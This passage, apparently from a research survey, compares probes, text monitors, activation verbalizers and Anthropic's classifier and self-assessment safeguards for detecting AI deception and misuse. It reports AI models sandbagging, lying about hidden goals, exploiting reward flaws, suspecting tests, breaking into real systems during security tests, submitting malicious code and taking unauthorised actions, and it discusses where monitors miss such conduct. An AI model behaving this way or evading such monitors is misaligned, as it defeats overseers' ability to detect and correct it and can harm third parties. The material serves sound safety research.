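The UK AI Security Institute ran into the same problem when it compared probes with text monitors in 2025. In *White Box Control at UK AISI Update on Sandbagging*, Bloom and Cooney describe a first experiment in which the institute told Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to do badly on test questions without being obvious about it. An answer counted as sandbagging if the model got the question wrong with this instruction and right without it. The probe was trained on simple true and false statements from a model told to play an honest or dishonest person. It worked very well throughout, while the text monitor, which read the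 model's reasoning, did worse as the questions became harder. The monitor seemed to infer sandbagging from mistakes it could recognise, so it had less evidence when it could not solve the question itself.

The institute then tried a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on multi-step hacking exercises. The instruction to do badly lowered the model's success rate from 46% to 26%. The probes' AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99, depending on how the researchers combined the token scores, compared with 0.74 for the text monitor. With a threshold set on ordinary chats, the better version wrongly flagged 2% of the honest attempts and caught 88% of the sandbagging (15 of only 17 transcripts).

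The researchers were still surprised by how much worse both kinds of monitor had become. An honest model also guesses and gives up on hard tasks, which can look like deliberate underperformance. But UK AISI's *Why we're working on white box control* reports that the probes were also less accurate when the larger model did simple tasks, so task difficulty was not the only cause. Probe performance fell too, though unevenly, on models that the institute had trained, rather than instructed, to sandbag.

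The text monitor in the first experiment was not given the instruction to sandbag. Including it would have made the test trivial, because the instruction appeared in all of the sandbagging examples and none of the honest ones. But the researchers acknowledge that the activations for the model's answer could still contain traces of the instruction. One commenter objected that the probe might be detecting those traces rather than any thinking about how to sandbag. A member of the team replied that the probe probably detected something like lying or wrongness, since it had learned from unrelated statements, but conceded that the evidence for this was not strong.

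*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test that the institute ran later that year. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to find them. The two sandbagging models imitated a weaker model so closely that reading transcripts was of little use. Deception probes correctly flagged one of them across many tasks. But the first team had also given some of the models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, and these set off false alarms. The second team relied too heavily on transcripts and classified only one of the five models correctly.

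The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts, but the investigators had trouble using it. Taylor and colleagues say the probe results were hard to trust because the team could not easily interpret them, calibrate them or check them against known cases. In a second phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single worked example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but training sometimes improved honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

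These models may be a poor guide to real sandbagging. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that a genuinely deceptive model would probably need to reason about when and how to underperform, which could make it easier to catch. The finding that probes get worse on larger models may not generalize either. In 2026, Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors (a text monitor, two probes and one based on word probabilities) on 31 models instructed to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. Results differed sharply on 13 models trained to lie, and the researchers concluded that existing detectors could not support confident claims about when a model was lying.

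### When nothing shows in the text

Supporters of probes can reply that most of these tests involve behaviour that leaves evidence in the text, such as a hint, a suspicious command or a wrong answer. A good reader can find such evidence, so activations can add little. A better test would focus on lies that no reader could detect from the text.

For a single model, the text determines the activations, as Gao's equation shows. If two identical transcripts differ in honesty, the difference must come from something the monitor has not seen or from the models' weights. A decisive test could therefore keep the text the same and change the weights. Researchers could train one copy of a model to pursue goal 1 and another to pursue goal 2, train both to deny having a hidden goal, and then ask each copy about each goal.

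| | Denies having goal 1 | Denies having goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to pursue goal 1 | Lie | Honest |
| Model trained to pursue goal 2 | Honest | Lie |

If both models deny each goal in the same words, a text monitor must give them the same score for that goal, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe that only recognised which model it was reading would also score 0.5, because each model lies once and tells the truth once. To do better, a monitor has to detect whether the denial conflicts with that model's goal.

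Hollinsworth and colleagues made both comparisons. For the pair of models described earlier, which gave the same denial, the probe's AUROC was 0.995. The second comparison was between each model's denials of its own goal and its denials of goals it did not have. Across eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. The probes had learned mainly from statements that contradicted facts earlier in a conversation, so they had not simply memorised these models' secrets. A text monitor could learn a particular model's secrets from labelled examples, but a developer looking for an unknown goal would have no such examples.

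This is strong evidence that internal signals can help when the text shows nothing, but activations may not be necessary. The comparison of "Yes" and "No" probabilities described earlier had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The test may also have been easier because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor had detected from the model's written reasoning, then removed that reasoning before running the probe. A model that lies without explicitly thinking about it could be harder to catch.

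The weakest result came from a model trained to underperform at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the hidden goal. When they put an example of its behaviour into the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but researchers could explain every failure of the probe as a missing belief unless they establish what the model believes before they see the probe's scores.

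A model's apparent belief can also depend on the setting. The researchers trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company that rents out computing power, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with users on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, but only 2% of its denials when a free user asked about the same goal. An auditor who asked as a free user would probably have cleared the model.

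In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues did establish beliefs in advance. They asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then pressed the model to switch by showing it a supposed answer key. On most of the larger models, both the probe and the yes-or-no probabilities detected the switched answers almost perfectly. But a text monitor that knew the subject could often have spotted a wrong answer, so this test does not isolate lies that are undetectable from the transcript. A more convincing test would combine beliefs established in advance with identical transcripts, and use models whose dishonesty had arisen in ordinary training. Researchers would also need to fix the alarm threshold beforehand and compare the probe with the model's own word probabilities.

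## Translating activations into sentences

A probe can catch a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript, but it gives the reviewer only a number, and someone has to decide beforehand what it should detect. Activation verbalizers are meant to overcome both limits by describing a model's activations in ordinary language, so a reviewer may learn something nobody thought to ask about. If the descriptions were reliable, activations would be as easy to read as a transcript. At present, many descriptions contain false statements, and a reader can check only some of them.

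### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so developers cannot train a verbalizer on right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got around this by training two models together. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair is called an autoencoder because it compresses the activation, in this case into English text, and then restores it.

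Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

loss = average of ‖h − r(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and r(z) is the activation the reconstructor produces from z. For example, if activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the original were (0.6, 0.8) and the rebuilt version (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

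The researchers report results as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where m is the average of all the activations. An autoencoder that ignored its input and always returned m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always returning m gave an average squared distance of 0.40 and the autoencoder's loss was 0.12, the FVE would be 0.70.

Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to bring each rebuilt activation closer to the original. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, writing several descriptions of the same activation and becoming more likely to write the ones that led to a better reconstruction. A penalty limits how far its writing drifts from how it wrote at the start.

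Both models begin as copies of the model under study, but a plain copy has never received an activation as input and produces nonsense when asked to describe one. The researchers therefore first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. Claude was given the texts but not the activations, so its summaries were guesses. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's summary from the activation at each cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This initial training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

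The method requires too much computation for routine monitoring of everything a model does. Describing each token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. Investigators therefore have to choose which passages to examine.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

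Anthropic used the method in 2026 to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". An investigator who read only the transcript might have concluded that "vodka" caused the switch.

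The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five such conversations, which had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to focus persistently on the user's supposed native language. The researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. This is strong corroboration because the faulty examples exist independently of anything the verbalizer wrote, but finding them does not by itself prove that they caused the behaviour.

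In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to run code to get the answer. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. They referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the conflict and had not planned to mislead anyone. To check whether the model had calculated the answer early, they used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed one for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. The graphs support the early calculation, but the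 conclusion about the model's intent still rests mostly on the descriptions.

The most important finding for safety testing was that Opus 4.6 seemed to suspect it was being tested more often than it said. The remark about "a constructed scenario" quoted earlier came from a test in which Claude learns that an engineer involved in plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

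The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the verbalizer describe the activation at each, and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports signs of suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced any, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. With 50 descriptions per transcript, even a 0.1% error rate on each would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts if the errors were independent, so the difference between tests and ordinary use is more informative than the percentages.

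Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. Besides comparing tests with ordinary use, they made two kinds of intervention:

- They added a pattern to the model's activations that they had derived from prompts stating that a test was under way. Signs of suspicion became more common in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the pattern made them less common.
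- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Signs of suspicion fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These checks make it likely that the verbalizer was detecting something real, but each has a less interesting possible explanation. The verbalizer may have only read back the pattern that the researchers had added. The rewritten prompts also looked less like exam questions, and the layout of test questions has misled probes for test awareness before. A model can encode that a text looks like a benchmark question without concluding that someone is testing it. The researchers say the measure is suitable for comparing conditions but not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

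The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states in writing. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, yet the verbalizer picked up suspicion in fewer transcripts than a reader of the text did. This is partly because the measure samples only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

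### Editing a description to change behaviour

If a description captures something the model is using, changing the description should make it possible to change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by giving Opus 4.6 a system prompt indicating that even numbers would be rewarded. When a user then asked for a random odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward, though the verbalizer's descriptions did mention it. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

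This is good evidence that the description was related to the model's choice, because the edit did not mention which number to give. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service. In a similar experiment, they tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", but the edit worked only about half the time.

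A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study, and had picked up dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the habits. According to Anthropic, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use the verbalizer but had no access to the training data, compared with under 3% when it had other tools. The verbalizer mainly helped the agent connect the habits to a single motive, and did not help it find significantly more of them. A verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

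### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The verbalizer's statements about the text are easier to check than its statements about the model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against the document. Haiku rated as true 64% of claims about the general theme, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a plausible chronicle that the passage did not mention.

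Training does not always remove such errors, even though a false description should make an activation harder to rebuild. In a smaller replication on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, researchers trained one autoencoder on honest summaries by Claude and another on summaries that they had told Claude to make false. By the end of training, the first had an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, but 92.4% of the first one's claims and 99.3% of the second one's were implausible. The first had become less accurate during joint training. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, about 0.61, but its claims were far more often true.

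The loss cannot tell a true description from a false one that the reconstructor knows how to interpret. Take a verbalizer that is always right, and make it write "cat" wherever it would have written "dog" and the other way round. If the reconstructor learns the same swap, it produces the same activations as before. In general, for any reversible change s to the descriptions, a reconstructor that first undoes the change gives

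r(s⁻¹(s(z))) = r(z),

so the loss stays the same. Only the warm start and the penalty for drifting away from it favour the ordinary meanings of the words. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE went on rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on odd spellings or word order. But these tests would not detect the swap, because a false statement about cats is still about cats after it is paraphrased or translated.

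A description can also succeed when only a little of it is true. In the replication, Claude's false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the researchers trained another autoencoder on only the last paragraph of each honest summary, which dealt with that final word, it reached an FVE of 0.67. A few accurate words may therefore have supplied most of the information needed for reconstruction, so errors in the rest of the description could have had little effect.

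Some false details even help the reconstructor. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that the performer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but together they convey that the sentence reveals someone's real name and that the surname ends in "ell". The reconstructor can use that information, and training rewards the verbalizer for supplying it.

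Lek and colleagues found the same mix of useful information and false claims in descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Yet 76% to 93% of the claims in those descriptions contradicted the text or had no support in it. When the researchers trained three autoencoders of their own, such claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in Claude's autoencoders. Neither result suggests that more training of the same kind would solve the problem.

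The loss can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor must return a vector of length 1. Without a description, it might guess (1, 0). The squared distances from the four possibilities are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. If the verbalizer correctly describes the activation as "horizontal", only the first two possibilities remain, but their distances of 0 and 4 still average 2, so the description doesn't reduce the expected loss.

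Lek and colleagues designed a different reward to fix this. Their reconstructor receives the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to remove the noise. In the example, a noisy copy of (1, 0) might lie about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "horizontal" would then indicate which was the original. The table shows the share of claims that contradicted the text or had no support in it.

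| Model described | Anthropic's released version | Retrained with the usual reward | Trained with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | n/a | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as informative as before, so the new reward is an improvement, but most of the claims were still unsupported.

These percentages do not measure how often a verbalizer is wrong about the model, because an activation can contain a prediction or plan that has not yet appeared in the text. In the rhyming experiment, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet to complete, and the verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. A judge comparing the description with the text so far would have marked that claim as unsupported, but the model went on to end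 the couplet with "rabbit". A judge can tell from the text that a quotation is invented, but may not be able to tell whether a claim about a plan or motive is true or false.

### Asking questions of an activation

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers specific questions instead of writing open-ended descriptions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about a model's hidden instructions or about simple properties of a text, such as whether a review was positive. In others, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after those the activations came from. To ask a question, the researchers put placeholder tokens in front of it and add the activations to the oracle's own activations at those positions.

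Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four auditing tasks. They also take much less compute to train than an autoencoder. But the wording of a question can suggest the answer. If an investigator had asked an oracle whether Opus 4.6 represented its user as Russian, the oracle could have answered "yes" based on the question alone. The autoencoder's output mentioned the subject without a prompt, so it is stronger evidence.

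Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this weakness in oracles they trained themselves. Rewording a question could shift an oracle's test score by up to ten points. When they asked why a model had given an answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle's output was a made-up story about choosing a memorable brand name.

### Whether the knowledge belongs to the verbalizer

A verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own, so a correct answer may not have come from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in two earlier methods. The paper first used a standard test in which a model reads a text that mentions, for example, a country, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the model's activations. As a text-only baseline, an ordinary copy of the same model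 received the text and the question. With Llama 3.1, the better verbalizer and the baseline were both right 64% of the time. With Ministral, the baseline was right 68% of the time and the verbalizer 61%. High scores on this test therefore do not show that a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the text.

Li and colleagues then tested verbalizers on facts they had not been trained on. They trained a model on biographies of fictional people with invented countries, foods and sports, and tested whether verbalizers that had never seen the biographies could report these facts from the model's activations. Both methods scored zero in every category, though the model had learned the facts. The researchers also taught the facts to the verbalizer but not to the model it was describing. A faithful verbalizer should then have scored zero, since the activations could not contain the answers. The two methods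 were right between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the category, because they reported facts from the verbalizer's own training.

The first result may overstate the problem, because the activations may have contained little of the information in a form that any method could extract. In a version of the test with at most ten possible answers per category, a simple probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The experiments also used fairly small models and did not cover natural language autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered secret words that were in neither the text nor the oracles' training data, so verbalizers can sometimes extract information that is only in the other model.

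The worry still applies to the audit of the modified Haiku model. Its verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional Oxford study. When it mentioned the study, the information might have come from the activation or from those weights. Either source would do for an auditor checking whether the model had learned about the study, but only a mention that came from the activation could be evidence that the model was acting on that knowledge when it wrote a particular recipe.

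### Confidence and misplaced trust

Readers could discount unreliable answers more easily if verbalizers gave useful confidence estimates. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested this on the secret-word task with four oracles, which were right between 17% and 65% of the time. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. For the largest Qwen model, the average rating was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. In one pair of examples, the oracle rated its confidence at 100% both times, but only one answer was correct.

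Asking the same question 20 times worked better. The most common answer came up in 75% of the samples for the correct case in that pair and in 10% for the incorrect one. Another approach gave the oracle a list of 20 possible words and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. This produced the best confidence estimates and raised every oracle's accuracy, more than doubling it in some cases. But an auditor looking for an unknown motive seldom has a list of candidates. Repeated sampling doesn't need one, but it takes 20 times as many queries, and an oracle that makes the same mistake every time would look reliable.

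Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a similar rule of thumb when they read descriptions. They trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims about the text were true more often. They have not shown that the rule also works for claims about what a model is thinking.

This matters because the descriptions are easy to believe. With only a probe score, a reviewer has to look for evidence in the transcript. A sentence such as the one about a constructed scenario reads like a confession, so a reviewer may look no further. In the experiments described earlier, explanations often made people more willing to accept wrong advice, even though people could see the material those explanations referred to. A reviewer who checks an activation description against the transcript and finds the theme correct may also trust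 the claim about motive, which nothing in the transcript supports.

A verbalizer is therefore better suited to investigations than to everyday alerts. The researchers who investigated the Russian replies treated the descriptions as a lead and then searched the training data, but a reviewer with five minutes per alert could not do that search. A description that shows nothing wrong also does not rule out a problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words, and a probe has detected information about a hint that verbalizers failed to express.

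### Anthropic's reasons for investing in such tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks work, but in December 2026 it announced that it was giving more weight to research likely to help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that monitors that read only text may soon miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less informative. Lindsey reports progress in turning activations into text but does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

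The other reason is that Anthropic has had real incidents to explain. In 2026, Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, after testers told them they were in a simulation. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Lindsey's team put considerable work into investigating these incidents. The investigations often depended on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its surroundings had influenced it.

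Reading a model's internals gives investigators evidence on those questions that doesn't depend on what the model wrote. A log shows which commands a model ran, but a model that mistook a company's server for part of an exercise could have run the same commands as one that suspected the server was real. The difference affects what a developer should do next, because clearer test conditions might prevent that mistake but wouldn't help with a model that disregards whether a server is real. Anthropic assessed that the models involved in the break-ins had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

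Investigators cannot settle such a question from a description of a model's activations alone, but they can test what the description suggests by changing the circumstances and rerunning the scenario. The UK institute did this with its own incident, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often.

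## Anthropic's safeguards that combine both kinds of signal

Anthropic already uses internal signals to choose which conversations a more compute-intensive, text-reading monitor should check, a more modest job than describing a model's thoughts. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes such a safeguard, meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude rate the safety of its own conversations, which makes the two kinds of monitor harder to distinguish.

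### A probe that calls in a classifier

The constitution in the name is a set of written rules about what Claude may and may not help with. Anthropic uses the rules to generate training conversations, so people chose the criterion even though one of the two monitors uses evidence they cannot read. The system works in three steps:

1. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reply, a linear probe scores every token from the model's activations. A running average keeps one odd token from raising an alarm.
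2. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this purpose. The classifier reads the request and the reply together, because some replies look harmless to anyone who has not seen the request.
3. The system combines the two scores and stops the reply if the result is too high.

The combined score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

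Suppose the system stops any reply with a final score above 0, and the probe's score is 2. If the classifier's score is −4, the final score is −0.7 and the reply continues. If the classifier's score is −1, the final score is 0.65 and the reply stops. A negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a positive probe score, but only if it is far enough below 0.

Training the probe was difficult because each label covered a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score partway through. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that shared opening. Anthropic instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange then has very little effect on training, but training heavily penalizes a confident harm score anywhere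 in a harmless exchange.

### What the probe saved and what it caught

The previous version used one classifier for requests and another for replies. Anthropic replaced these with a single classifier that read both, then added a less compute-intensive classifier to screen its traffic, and later replaced that screening classifier with the probe. At each stage, Anthropic paid people to look for ways around the system. In the table, a serious weakness is a single method that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

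| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous version | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

Most of the last saving comes from replacing the small first-stage classifier with a probe. The small classifier ran on all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the two-classifier system's cost. The larger one examined about 10% of traffic and accounted for the remaining 6.4 of the 27.8 points. The probe costs almost nothing and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, whose share should therefore fall to around 3.5 points, the figure in the table. An earlier paper put the 2025 system's overhead at 23% of the cost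 of running the model. On that basis, the new system would add less than 1%.

The evidence on detection is weaker. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight questions. But at the two-classifier system's rate, they would have found only 1.7 serious weaknesses in that many attempts, so finding one is little evidence that the probe made the system harder to defeat. Paid testers had also found no method that worked on all eight questions against the two-classifier system, but experts outside that programme later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

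Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% that the earlier paper reported, a more than sevenfold improvement, but its own table gives 0.073% for the previous version. Both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one. The 0.05% rate alone doesn't show how many of those refusals would have been mistakes.

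A test on about 7,000 stored exchanges gives better evidence that the two signals complement each other. Anthropic set every system to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, so none could do better just by flagging more. The probe did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did much better than either alone. Pairing two classifiers helped only modestly. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Anthropic chose the weights for each pair on the same test data, which slightly inflates the pairs' results, though equal weights did about as well for the probe and classifier. McKenzie and colleagues similarly found that their cascades sometimes outperformed both of their parts.

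The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did. A false alarm affects the blocked user immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a journalist who asked the later model Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" was switched to a less capable model. The question later got a normal answer. Anthropic says it deliberately gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a wide "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

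### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Blocking has to happen within moments, but a company can look for patterns of misuse later. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

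The method takes little extra computing because Claude has already processed the conversation. A language model stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to start again with each new token. If a conversation has 20,000 tokens, a separate monitor has to process all of them, while self-assessment might add 100. The Chinese news site Ifeng, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), reports that the extra computing is under 2%.

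Self-assessment therefore uses internal state that people cannot read to produce output that any reviewer can read. But judging by the replays that Oldfield and colleagues ran, the stored state probably holds little that the same model couldn't recover by rereading the conversation. The main advantage over an equally capable text monitor is probably the lower cost, which lets Anthropic use its best models on every conversation.

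Zhang and colleagues report that, with the false-positive rate held at 1%, self-assessment on Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of those that called for urgent review. The stronger classifier is a prompted language model, so these figures measure agreement with another monitor. Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them. Self-assessment would flag about 62 of those 80, and its true coverage could be from 62% to 82%, depending on how many of the other 20 it caught. Some of its apparent false positives may also be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

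Ifeng gives some reasons to think that Claude is doing more than matching patterns. Across four model sizes, coverage rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, at the same false-positive rate. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, coverage of the missing category hardly fell. But Claude learned to write its assessments from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it may have learned that model's blind spots too. If the classifier used as the benchmark shares those blind spots, they would not show up in the 78% and 94% figures.

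Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce far more false alerts than people could read. According to Ifeng, Anthropic therefore groups each day's flags by organisation and sends reviewers the accounts with several high-priority ones. Suppose an account has 20 harmless conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag. The chance of three or more flags is about one in 1,000. An account with ten harmful conversations, each with a 78% chance of a flag, would almost certainly get at least three. But one user's false flags are rarely independent. A toxicologist who asks similar questions all day may trigger the same false flag every time.

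Grouping flags has uncovered large-scale misuse that single alerts might have missed, and Zhang and colleagues report that other methods had not identified it. According to Ifeng, one business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US clearing house for such cases.

Anthropic does not use self-assessment to block replies. Ifeng reports that in a test, blocking reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could learn from each block what had triggered it and try again. They get no such feedback when the flag stays hidden.

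### Whether a model can be trusted to judge itself

Whatever fooled Claude into helping may also fool it when it reviews the conversation. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate classifier understands less but is isolated from the prompt that misled the main model. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment, for subtle cases, and fixed controls that a model cannot bypass through persuasion.

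However, the weakness that let the misuse happen need not spoil the review, because models sometimes help with a request that they would recognise as harmful if asked to classify it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post, calls this a lack of "metacognitive coherence" and argues that more powerful models are better at detecting misuse. If so, a separate question after the reply can bring out a judgment that the model had failed to act on.

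The reply works for misuse by a user, where Claude has nothing to hide, but it is much less reassuring about Claude's own misconduct. Ifeng reports that self-assessment has recorded cases in which Claude took actions its user had not authorised, so it can catch some misconduct. But a model that deceives its user in a response could also lie in the assessment that follows, and it is plausible that a model would have the skill to do so. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

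In one case, Anthropic had Claude review claims about Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked whether a draft report on the company's risks was accurate. Claude first declared its conflict of interest. It called the section it was reviewing largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident in full. Self-review can therefore produce unwelcome findings, but a model with something to conceal could have written much the same review and omitted what it wanted to hide.

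### When a second monitor helps

Suppose two monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the harmful cases, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both monitors always miss the same cases. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

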